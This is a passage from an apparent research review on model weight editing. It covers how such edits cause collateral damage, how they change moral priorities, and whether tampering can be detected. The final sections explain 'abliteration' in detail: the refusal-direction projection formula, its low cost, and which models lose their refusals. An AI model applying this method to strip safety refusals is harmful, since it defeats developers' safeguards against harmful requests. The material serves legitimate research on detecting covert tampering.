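The mistake was harmless for most facts because the two keys are usually similar. In nearly all the collapses on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. The first token in these models has no earlier token to draw information from, so its key is quite unlike the key for the same word later in a text. The Llama and Mistral models that Yang and colleagues tested put a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too. Llama 2's 21 original cases instead involved names that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and Yang and colleagues did not find out why.

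The fix was to use the averaged key everywhere. Across the edits that had made GPT-2 XL collapse, the highest perplexity fell from 26,085 to 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8, and Llama 2 no longer collapsed either. But many of the repaired edits then failed to take effect, and on GPT-2 XL only 5 per cent succeeded. Adding a random passage before the test question, to match the conditions of the edit, raised that rate to 100 per cent. The worst recorded damage therefore came from dividing by a number close to zero, and isn't evidence that facts are hard to separate.

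### Long sequences of edits

Repeatedly editing the same model does damage it, although the coding mistake exaggerated the damage at first. With 85 dangerous facts among 21,919, a random sequence of 2,000 edits to GPT-J would include about eight of them. Gupta and colleagues compared the two versions of ROME over 5,000 successive edits. A combined score for edit success, rephrasings and similar subjects was 57.5 out of 100 with the original code and 80.2 with the repaired code. Even so, the weight changes kept growing and performance on other tasks gradually declined. MEMIT deteriorates too. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) followed GPT-J through 2,000 successive edits and found a continuous decline on similar subjects, although ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

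Edits also harm general abilities. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, from arithmetic to summarising conversations. Scores mostly fell as edits accumulated, which they attributed to updates that change the weights more than the new facts require. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, measured how much the weights of GPT-2 XL grew. By the end of a sequence of edits, the sum of the absolute weights in the edited layer had risen by 317 per cent with ROME and 61 per cent with MEMIT. Ordinary fine-tuning changed this sum by at most 0.27 per cent. Both groups got better results by restricting each update. Gu and colleagues limited it to the weights with the largest relative changes. Xu and colleagues limited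 it to the few dimensions that mattered most for the new fact, which preserved over 70 per cent of general abilities.

The damage does not always come quickly. Yang and colleagues made 107 consecutive ROME edits to Llama 2, excluding facts known to cause collapse. None of the model's scores on six ability tests fell by more than one and a half points, too little to recognise as damage without the original model for comparison. Making the same edits with MEMIT cut the share of factual questions answered correctly from 18.6 to 1.2 per cent, so the choice of method can matter more than the number of edits.

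AlphaEdit extended the safe range to thousands of edits. Fang and colleagues report that Llama 3 kept its scores on six language tasks through 3,000 edits, while earlier methods had brought them close to zero by 2,000. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed this stability up to 3,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. On Llama 3, the edit success rate was 99 per cent after 2,000 edits but 49 per cent after 5,000. By 10,000, the model's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions from over 0.8 to below 0.1. On GPT-J, the success rate dropped to 48 per cent at 5,000 edits but was back at 98 per cent by 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the recovery was real.

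Whether the method works also depends on the model's design. It worked well on Qwen 2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the perceptron's output before adding it to the residual stream, which probably breaks the assumption that a change in the weights produces a proportional change in the stream.

One of their tests, which is closer to values, mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Llama 3's score held until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply, so enough edits to plain facts changed which requests it declined. The drop gave no early warning, because the model's knowledge scores were falling at about the same point.

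The generated text may have been a more immediate sign of damage. In Suresh and Hariharan's runs, the models wrote incoherently after 2,000 edits, although their probability scores matched the published ones. Fixing a bug in the text-generation program appeared to correct the output of the unedited models but not that of the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the remaining problem came from the software or from the editing. If editing caused it, anyone who read a paragraph of the output would have noticed damage that the standard scores for edits did not show.

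### Subtler failures

Almost any benchmark will detect damage as crude as collapse or lost abilities, but facts close to the edited ones can change much earlier. The table below gives results on CounterFact. Its last two columns show how often the true answer about a similar subject remained more probable than the false one.

| Method and model | Edits | Successful edits (%) | Similar subjects, before (%) | Similar subjects, after (%) | Source |
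|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 75.4 | Meng and colleagues |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 83.5 | 73.7 | Meng and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Qwen 2.5 | 2,000 in sequence | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 | Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2,000 in sequence | 98.9 | 89.5 | 67.9 | Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 5,000 in sequence | 49.0 | 89.5 | 49.5 | Suresh and Hariharan |

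The first Llama 3 row is the most informative because it shows damage that ability tests alone would have missed. After 2,000 edits, the model had lost more than 20 points on similar subjects, but its scores on the six language tasks had not changed. Null-space projection protects the facts used to build $K_0$, and with them most ordinary text, but it does not guarantee protection for facts outside that sample.

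Edits can also fail in the opposite way, leaving related facts unchanged when they should change. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. Similarly, if an edit changed the capital of France to Lyon, a consistent model would also change its answers about where the French government sits. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which edits failed to carry over to related facts.

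An edit that fails to carry over to related questions isn't collateral damage as defined here, because nothing unwanted has changed. But it leaves the model contradicting itself, and an observer can find a contradiction without a reference copy. If someone edits the office assistant to falsely name the company's printer as the cheapest on the market, it might still list the real prices when asked for a table of them. Editing a priority instead of a fact would leave fewer contradictions to find.

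### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues (May 2026) suspected that related facts stay the same because ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place and merely overpower it. To test this, they trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same shape as the edited matrix, which switches off the same weights in every edited copy of a model. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the inserted one, switched off few weights and kept the rest of the model's output close to the unedited version. If each edit depended on different weights, a single mask could not undo edits to facts outside its training set.

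The mask for ROME was trained on 3,000 edits and tested on 1,700 others. Across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and with both editing methods, one mask reversed 68 to 82 per cent of unseen edits by switching off 4.5 to 15.3 per cent of the weights in one edited layer.

The researchers then traced what each layer contributed to the final answer in two of the models. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was 35 times its normal size. Attention in later layers carried this amplified signal to the output, while the later perceptrons behaved much as they did for unedited facts. Llama 3.2 showed a smaller increase at the edited layer and a surge in attention several layers later. The mask removed the surge in both models.

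The reversals are strong evidence that the old facts survive. The same mask was used for every fact, so it could not have contained the answer for a subject outside its training set. That answer must have come from the rest of the network.

Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that ROME needs the masked weights to suppress old knowledge. This evidence is less decisive, because switching off a tenth of a layer could hinder an edit there for other reasons, and more than a third of the edits still succeeded without the masked weights.

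Suppressing a fact need not do much damage to the rest of the model. One ROME edit raised Llama 3.2's perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.59, although on GPT-2 XL the average rose from 17.8 to 44.5. Holmov and colleagues cite work in which adversarial prompts made edited models return to their original facts. If edits to values work the same way, an assistant's old priorities might still be present and could reappear under unusual wording. An observer might then detect the tampering through inconsistent behaviour, even if every ability test came back normal.

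### A successful edit does not show where a fact sits

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their view that facts are stored in the middle-layer perceptrons. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where the effects in causal tracing had also been strongest. However, changing an answer by editing a site shows only that the site can influence the answer.

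In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used methods adapted from whole-model alignment to find the best possible edit to a language model's internal representations at any chosen location. In one case where the evidence for a particular location had looked strong, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit gives little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

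This is less surprising given that the residual stream is a running sum, so a large enough vector from layer 18 can outweigh the contributions of a dozen other layers without altering any of them. Holmov and colleagues observed something close to this. MEMIT edits six layers to produce the kind of change that ROME produces by editing one, and Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. The site does affect the quality of an edit, since ROME edits at other tokens generalised badly or spilled over to other subjects. But a good site for an edit may hold little of the original knowledge.

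This weakens one intuition behind the self-revealing claim, that an editor has to change the weights that store a value and will disturb whatever else they store. If the editor can control the behaviour by changing weights elsewhere, the collateral damage depends mainly on which other inputs activate the edited weights. ROME's covariance matrix and AlphaEdit's projection are both meant to keep that set of inputs small.

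## Editing moral judgements and priorities directly

Edits to facts can unintentionally change a model's moral behaviour. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to change people's gender, citizenship or field of work in GPT-J. Three annotators then compared 252 pairs of texts that the model wrote before and after an edit. Most of the gender edits changed a man to a woman, and the texts that followed were clearly more sexist. In one, GPT-J described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". Citizenship edits, mostly from a European country to an Asian, Middle Eastern or African one, made the texts more xenophobic and slightly more racist. The edits also made GPT-J less accurate about other facts about the person. After a gender edit, its top answer for the person's field of work was right 7 per cent of the time, down from 24 per cent.

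Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) found in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* that a single ROME edit on a sensitive subject could make a Llama 2 chat model give more unethical answers to other questions, mostly on the same topic. If an edit can change moral behaviour this easily by accident, an editor might also be able to change it on purpose.

### Moral choices as editable triples

ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) fitted moral choices into that form and called the method Behavior Editing. The subject is a scenario and the object is what the model would do in it. In one scenario, students discuss who did what in a group project, and the editor can replace "give credit to my teammates" with "exaggerate my contributions". In a variant, the subject is an action and the object is a verdict on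 it, such as "wrong".

The paper's benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. The scenarios range from everyday social norms to dilemmas such as a family asking a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who can no longer speak. On open models, ROME and masked fine-tuning (a restricted form of further training) were highly effective at producing the chosen response, whether it was kinder or more harmful than the original.

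More importantly, single edits also affected scenarios that the editor did not touch. Huang and colleagues made one edit at a time and measured moral accuracy, the share of a model's answers that match a dataset's labels, on whole datasets. Moral accuracy changed across models and at every level of difficulty, and the two weight-editing methods generally changed it more than putting the new behaviour in the prompt did. Edits about justice and virtue were the easiest to make, and edits about duties were the hardest.

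The paper's formal goal requires the edited model to answer every input outside the edited set exactly as before. The broad shift fails that standard, although the paper presents it as a capability of the method. The shift is collateral damage if the editor wanted to change only one scenario, but a success if the editor wanted a generally more selfish model, since a single example produced it.

However, a drop in moral accuracy is hard to interpret. The datasets contain roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, so a model that gave the same verdict on everything would score about 50 per cent. A fall towards that level could mean that the model's values had become worse, or only that it had started to repeat the edited answer regardless of the action.

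### What the ability tests could have shown

Someone tampering with a model would want to keep its abilities intact, so Huang and colleagues tested edited copies of Llama 3 on four standard datasets. BoolQ and NaturalQuestions test general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the fourth tests whether the model can tell if one statement follows from another. Averaged over five edits, neither weight-editing method changed any score by more than 1.2 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that such edits are very hard to detect.

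These tests were poorly suited to finding the damage at issue. Llama 3 scored 62.2 per cent on BoolQ before any edit. About 62 per cent of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "True" would do just as well, and the score may not have depended on knowledge. The GSM8K score was 99.6 per cent, which is suspiciously high for a model of this size told to give only the final number. The other two scores had more room to fall, and they are evidence against a large loss of ability. But five edits are too few to catch failures as rare as ROME's collapses, and none of the four datasets tests honesty, tone or moral judgement.

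One edit changed answers about other scenarios in the moral datasets, while general abilities held steady as far as these tests could measure. That fits the idea that values are entangled with one another but only loosely with abilities. To notice the edit, an observer would have had to ask moral questions and know how the original model answered them.

### Conduct has no fixed name

Most questions about the Space Needle contain the words "Space Needle". ROME relies on this, because its edit responds to the key at the end of the subject's name. Conduct is harder to identify by a fixed phrase, since people can describe the same act in many ways.

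In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) measured how much this matters. They used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 edits drawn from four ethical traditions: duty-based ethics, care ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. Each edit replaces a conventional judgement with an unusual one. For example, cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". They then reworded either the verb ("shows" for "demonstrates") or the action ("bending the rules during an exam"). The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL produced the new judgement.

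| Method | Original wording | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 79 | 27 |
| MEMIT, 300 edits together | 93 | 80 | 26 |
| LoRA | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63 | 18 | 16 |

ROME did far better with reworded facts, where the subject's name stayed the same. With moral judgements, a new description of the action produces a different key, and the edit mostly has no effect. The edited model may therefore label cheating on an exam creative but bending the rules during an exam dishonest. An observer could find that contradiction without a reference copy. LoRA edits produce far fewer such contradictions, so they would be harder to detect this way. Ripa and Davies suggest that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through the weights than facts are, but ROME's dependence on the subject's wording explains most of the gap without that assumption.

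The edits appeared to leave other judgements almost unchanged. For each edit, Ripa and Davies took ten different actions to which the original judgement should still apply and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. The average change was 0.0004 for ROME and 0.0009 for LoRA, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this test limited, and the changes may be small only because the original probabilities were low. If the model gives "dishonesty" a probability of 0.001, an edit that halves it changes it by only 0.0005. In care ethics and virtue ethics, where the changes were smallest, GPT-2 XL gave the conventional and unusual judgements almost equal probability before any edit, which suggests that both probabilities were low.

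Completing a sentence about cheating is also very different from deciding whether to cheat. Neither CounterMoral nor BehaviorBench systematically varies how much is at stake on each side of a choice, so neither can show whether an edit changed the model's priorities or only its answers.

### Answering a different question

Ji did vary the stakes, using the workshop dilemmas described earlier, in which a group can keep a promise to a few people or break it to help more. To avoid mistaking a habit of answering "B" for a moral preference, Ji presented every case twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and counted a choice only if the model picked the same workshop both times.

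The first experiment, the one with the copied weights, used 12 small classifiers. Each received word counts from the two descriptions, $x$, and a three-part flag, $e_q$, marking which question it had to answer. It scored the options with

$$\text{scores} = c + V\tanh(a + W_q e_q + W_x x)$$

The other symbols are trained weights, and the flag selects one of the three columns of $W_q$. The columns correspond to the questions of which workshop the group should choose, which one keeps the promise, and which one helps more people. Ji replaced the "choose" column with a copy of the "helps more people" column and changed no other weights.

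Before the edit, all 12 networks kept the promise in every conflict. After it, they chose the larger group in every conflict. They still answered both factual questions perfectly, and still chose correctly when the promised workshop was also the larger one. Random changes of the same size to the same column reversed the networks' choices in almost no conflicts, but did more visible damage than the deliberate edit, cutting accuracy on those easy choices to 91.1 per cent.

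These seemingly perfect scores overstate the edit's success. The factual answers could not have changed, because the edit never touched the columns that produce them. When asked what the group should choose, the edited networks instead computed the answer to "which option helps more people?" Ji calls this effect task substitution, as the networks had not come to place more value on the number of people helped.

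The original test could not reveal this because it counted every switch to the larger group as a success. The broken promises showed up only when Ji scored the same answers against a policy of keeping promises unless breaking one would help at least three more people. When the difference was smaller, the unedited networks had kept every promise and the edited ones kept none, even abandoning four people who had a promise in favor of five who did not.

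The same approach would work on the office assistant. An observer could raise the price of the company's printer step by step and see when the assistant stops recommending it. A high enough price should outweigh a priority, so if the assistant still recommends the printer at ten times the price of an equivalent rival, it is giving a fixed answer. But this test detects only the target change, and only if the observer already suspects the company.

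### Changing what a promise is worth

Copying a factual answer cannot make a formal pledge count for more than an ordinary promise, so Ji's second experiment required an edit to do exactly that. A small transformer read the descriptions and extracted the type of commitment and the number of people each workshop would help. A separate component then gave each workshop the score

$$n + w$$

where $n$ is the number of people and $w$ is the weight of the commitment, which is zero if the group promised nothing. Training had set $w$ to about 12.04 for an ordinary promise and 24.07 for a formal pledge. Because the test cases never differed by more than six people, a model that read them correctly would always honour its commitment.

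Ji changed the two numbers to 2.5 and 4.5. An ordinary promise should then give way when the alternative helps at least three more people, and a formal pledge when it helps at least five more. The table shows the percentage of cases, averaged over six training runs, in which the models made the choice in the column heading in both orders.

| Edit | Kept promise, gap 1–2 | Chose larger group over promise, gap 3–6 | Kept pledge, gap 1–4 | Chose larger group over pledge, gap 5–6 |
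|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 8.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary promise only | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Both numbers | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Copying the factual answer | 0.0 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Random, same size | 56.7 | 47.5 | 97.9 | 6.7 |

The two-number edit and the shortcut both scored 100.0 and 83.3 on the large gaps, but they differed on the small gaps. One model with the two-number edit kept a promise to three people when the alternative would help five, but broke it to help six. It kept a formal pledge to three people when the alternative would help six, but broke it to help eight. A changed priority should produce this pattern, in which both considerations still count but the balance between them has shifted.

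In every remaining failure with formal pledges, the model misread the number of people, sometimes mistaking a room number for it, so these failures had nothing to do with values.

The edit had one small side effect. The share of all choices in which the same workshop won in both orders fell from 98.1 to 96.8 per cent, because the new values created ties. When a formal pledge to $n$ people competes with an ordinary promise to $n + 2$, the scores are now $n + 4.5$ and $n + 2 + 2.5$, which are equal. The program breaks ties in favour of the first option, so swapping the labels changes the choice. Any two values whose difference was not a whole number would have avoided these ties. An observer without the original model would have had no reason to find 96.8 per cent suspicious.

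### Why this was an easy case

Ji's second model shows that a weight edit can change a priority selectively, with almost no damage, when the network stores the priority separately. The architecture guaranteed that separation, because Ji had trained the reader to extract commitments and numbers as explicit quantities, which a different component combined. Changing how much a promise counted therefore could not affect how well the model read. The two numbers also had a known meaning, because each was measured in people. An editor who wanted promises to yield at a gap of three could write 2.5.

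Nobody has labelled a language model's weights in this way. A model's preference for keeping promises may depend on thousands of weights that also affect how it interprets contracts or writes apologies, and the balance may vary by subject. An editor would first have to find the mechanism, if there is a single one, and then work out which change would move the threshold without removing it.

Less precise editing did visible damage even in very simple networks. Ji also made one-step gradient edits to the 322-parameter classifiers, pushing all their weights towards choosing the larger group. The smallest edit that had any effect switched the choice in 19 per cent of conflicts and lowered accuracy on which option helped more people by six percentage points. An edit twice as large switched 98 per cent and lowered accuracy by 15 points. A gradient method that took many small steps might do better,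 so these losses may be due more to the crude method than to a real obstacle.

Ji has planned a harder test, in which a separate AI agent would have to find a selective edit in a small language model trained on complete written prompts. The test has not yet taken place because none of three training attempts produced a suitable model. In the most successful attempt, changing the prompt's format disrupted the model's policy, and the model prioritized the promise in both orders in only a third of conflicts. A model like that has learned to answer certain prompts and has hardly any priority to edit.

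### Resisting orders to lie

Full-sized language models do respond to edits aimed at broad behaviour. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, from October 2026, describes one that makes models disobey orders to lie. The method runs a model on the same 25 questions with orders to answer falsely and with orders to answer truthfully. For each input $j$ to a weight matrix, it records the average activity under the false-answer orders, $n_j^F$, and under the truthful ones, $n_j^T$. With the usual settings, the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ then gets a score proportional to

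$$|W_{ij}|\,(0.27\,n_j^F - 0.73\,n_j^T)$$

A weight's score is positive only if its input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is told to answer falsely. The method takes the highest-scoring 4 per cent of weights in each matrix and shrinks them, deletes them or reverses their sign. Fewer than 1 per cent of the weights have positive scores, and editing only those worked just as well on the main test.

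Across five models, one edit raised the share of honest answers under instructions to deceive from 63.0 to 84.9 per cent. A second edit, built from instructions to be sexist, cut the share of sexist answers under such instructions from 57.9 to 24.3 per cent, and to 11.9 per cent when the prompt also included a request for fairness.

These edits had side effects that an ordinary user might notice. The researchers made 150 legitimate requests for false statements, such as a story in which a character believes something untrue. Llama complied with 96.7 per cent of them before the edit against lying and 68.0 per cent afterwards. Compliance fell most for role-play, from 98 to 54 per cent. When Llama didn't comply, it usually corrected the false claim and seldom refused. For example, if a user asked it to play a flat-earther, the character would admit that the Earth is round. Compliance fell by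 8 to 12 percentage points in three other models and rose slightly in a fifth. The edit against sexism also made Llama and Qwen worse at following harmless style instructions, such as talking like a pirate or writing in rhyme.

General abilities fell too, even though the researchers had limited the rise in perplexity. The edit against lying lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 points on Llama. Scores for following precise formatting instructions fell by 6.2 points on average. A careful editor could avoid part of this damage. When the researchers also rejected edits that lowered MMLU scores by more than two points in validation, the remaining edits still beat the best alternative method by 7.7 points on honesty. Reversing the method to make Llama lie more worked badly, increasing lying by about 12 points while raising perplexity by a fifth and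 reducing accuracy on neutral questions by 7 points.

The follow-up experiments suggest that the edits weakened part of the mechanism for obeying certain kinds of instruction, which is a narrower change than making the models more honest. Edits built from requests for false answers in a fictional story reduced lying by 22.2 points on average, compared with 13.5 for edits built from explicit orders to lie. If the method had found an intention to deceive, the explicit orders should have worked better. The edit against sexism also made Llama more honest under orders to lie, although its prompts did not involve lying. A weaker response to such instructions would also explain the trouble with pirates and role-play.

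The edit against lying also made almost no difference on test questions where honesty had a drawback and the model had to choose without an order. A model that gave honesty more weight should have answered those questions differently. An assistant with this edit might refuse an instruction to overstate a printer's speed, but still overstate it on its own when the true figure would lose the sale.

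## Removing refusal: a behaviour that depends on few directions

The edits against lying made models disobey one kind of instruction. Researchers have done much more work on edits with roughly the opposite effect, which make a chat model comply with harmful requests its developers trained it to refuse. Many people publish models edited this way, so refusal is the best-documented case of a small weight edit removing a safety behaviour.

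### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction $r$. Erasing the component along $r$ from a model's activations made it refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding $r$ made models refuse harmless requests too, and one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

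An editor can make the erasure permanent by changing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W$$

Because $r$ has length 1, $r^{\top}W' = r^{\top}W - (r^{\top}r)\,r^{\top}W = 0$. The new matrix therefore cannot write along $r$, whatever its input. For example, suppose $r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the original layer writes (5, 0). The overlap with $r$ is 3, so the edited layer writes (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which is perpendicular to $r$.

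The projection, like ROME's edit, is a rank-one change to each matrix. ROME's edit changes the output mainly for inputs that resemble one key, whereas the projection removes one component of the output for every input.

The geometry suggests that the edit should do little harm. A concept whose direction has a cosine of $c$ with $r$ keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length. In 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated concept typically loses about 0.01 per cent, and one with a cosine of 0.3 loses only about 5 per cent. The edit would do serious damage only if training had placed something useful very close to $r$, or if later layers depended heavily on the part that the edit removes.

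The first measurements found little collateral damage from removing refusal. In the largest model from each of five families, scores for general knowledge, school science and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, and Arditi and colleagues suspect that this explains the drop. An observer who had only the edited model could not recognise such small changes. The edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

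### What it costs in different models

Later comparisons found larger costs in some models. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* ("abliteration" is the common name for this kind of edit), measured how far eight edited models had moved from their originals on harmless prompts. The measure was the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the first token of a reply:

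$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

$P$ is the original model's distribution and $Q$ is the edited model's. The lowest divergence Young found, 0.043, means that tokens the original would choose are typically about 4 per cent more probable under the original than under the edited model. At the highest, 1.646, they are typically about five times as probable under the original.

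The table covers the three models that also have before-and-after ability scores. Young used an automated search to tune the edits behind the first four columns of figures. The last column is for two simpler methods. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals left, of 100 | Divergence | Knowledge | Mathematics | Mathematics, simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 16 | 0.043 | −0.5 | −4.5 | −1.0 and −0.2 |
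| Mistral 7B | 16 | 0.317 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 and −0.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 25 | 0.248 | −1.6 | −18.8 | +1.5 and −0.4 |

Yi's loss in mathematics is large enough for an attentive user to notice, and Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some mechanisms. But simpler methods left the same model's mathematics almost unchanged, so the loss may come from the editing method. The comparison is not quite fair, because Young reports refusal counts only for the tuned edits, and the simpler ones may have removed less refusal.

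Among the other five models, the edit left 2 refusals in Zephyr, whose developers had not trained it specifically for safety, and 54 in StableLM 2. StableLM 2 and Qwen 2.5 diverged most from their originals yet still refused most often, so removing refusals did not require a large divergence.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, November 2026) compared older and newer releases from the same developers. Three of the editing methods it tested remove one or more directions, while a fourth fits a low-rank change to each matrix without assuming that refusal has a direction. All the searches had the same limit on first-token divergence. An automatic judge then read the edited models' answers to 972 harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage it classed as refusals.

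| Model | Original | After direction-based edits | After fitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 76.8 | 3.9–47.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 89.9 | 14.0–74.3 | 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 45.2–73.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.3 | 40.4–90.1 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2 | 3.6–33.5 | 13.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 84.1 | 41.7–68.3 | 10.8 |
| Mistral Small (2024) | 55.7 | 3.7–32.8 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6 | 4.0–28.5 | 4.2 |

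Small differences in this table mean little. When Young repeated the searches on two smaller Qwen models with a different random seed, the remaining refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2.

The edited models mostly kept their abilities. Across 42 of them, including those smaller ones, the average change on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points, but one edit lowered OLMo 2's score on a programming test by 13.2 points. First-token divergence did not predict these losses, while divergence over whole answers to harmless prompts, which ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 per token, predicted them moderately well.

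The largest losses came from a control experiment. The rescaling of layer outputs that probably made AlphaEdit fail on Gemma 2 also occurs in Gemma 4 and both OLMo models, and it lets some of $r$ through even after the projection. When Young corrected one method for the rescaling, refusal fell further in all four models. But Gemma 4 lost 21.4 points on average and 53 on one programming test, a drop that anyone who asked it to write a program would probably have noticed.

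Some recent models can lose their refusals without such a loss of ability. Young also tested edited models that other people had published. One version of Qwen 3.8 refused 1.4 per cent of the harmful requests and one of OLMo 3.1 refused 0.7 per cent, while their average ability scores stayed within a point of the originals'. For refusal, at least, these two models are hard to reconcile with the claim that most practicable edits noticeably damage abilities.

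Models that reason in writing before they answer may be harder to edit cleanly, and Young switched that reasoning off. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, erased refusal directions from four such models. Compliance rose less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of their original value. This may be partly because these models decide whether to refuse while writing their reasoning. When the researchers held one chain of reasoning fixed, the final decision varied much less.

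### Changes that recur

Losses in mathematics and programming depend heavily on the model and the method. More consistently, edited models also refuse fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. Young found a significant drop in 41 of the 42 models. The exception was a Gemma 4 edit that had failed to remove refusal at all. This effect extends beyond the edit's target, but most people making these edits would welcome it, so it does not count as damage.

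Removing refusal can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to it. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models predict each week whether 60 Warsaw shares would rise or fall. The original Gemma and Qwen models made all 10,800 of their predictions without refusing, so the edits had no refusals to remove. Given identical evidence, the edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.11 in Qwen.

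One person made both edited models, and the experiment did not include a random edit of the same size, so the optimism could come from that editor's method or from disturbing the weights at all. Fafuła ruled out one other cause by discarding an entire Gemma run in which an outdated template, downloaded with the edited model, had garbled the prompt. Even if the effect is general, someone without the original model for comparison would see only rather optimistic analysis.

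### One direction, several, or a cone

Researchers disagree about how many directions refusal depends on. The best support for a single direction is how well it transfers between architectures. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, rotated a transformer's activation space to line up with that of Mamba, which has no attention. Removing the transformer's refusal direction from Mamba made it answer requests it would otherwise have refused, and removing a random direction of the same size had far less effect. The effect of removing the refusal direction was weaker in a third architecture, RWKV-6.

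*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusal depends on several directions. It separates 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and finds a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions has much the same effect, but removing one leaves other components of refusal in place. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share and further features that shape the style of each kind.

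On a third view, refusal occupies a cone, meaning every combination

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_kb_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

of a few basis directions $b_i$. *Minionese* (2026), a study of language-model safety in many languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who used gradient methods to find such cones. Any direction inside one can control refusal.

These views predict different kinds of damage. If refusal has one direction, an edit can remove all of it by removing one dimension, and any harm comes from concepts that lie close to $r$ or from a bad estimate of $r$. If refusal has several directions, removing one should leave some kinds of refusal intact, and removing each extra direction risks damaging a useful ability. If refusal directions form a cone, an editor could look for one that overlaps little with other abilities, so two edits that remove refusal equally well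 might do very different amounts of harm.

The evidence is inconclusive. In six of Young's eight larger models, the best one-direction edit removed more refusal than the edit that removed several directions, though Young's version of the multi-direction edit may understate how well the method can work. Yi's mathematics scores are consistent with the cone view, but a poor search could also explain them. Bosco and Srinivasan's results add a reason to suspect bad estimates. A direction measured in what a layer had just added to the residual stream controlled refusal, whereas one measured in the accumulated stream made the model's text degenerate.

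The self-revealing claim depends less on how many directions are removed than on what else the network represents along them. Removing six random directions out of 4,096 would shorten an unrelated concept's vector by only about 0.07 per cent.

### Recognising harm and refusing to help

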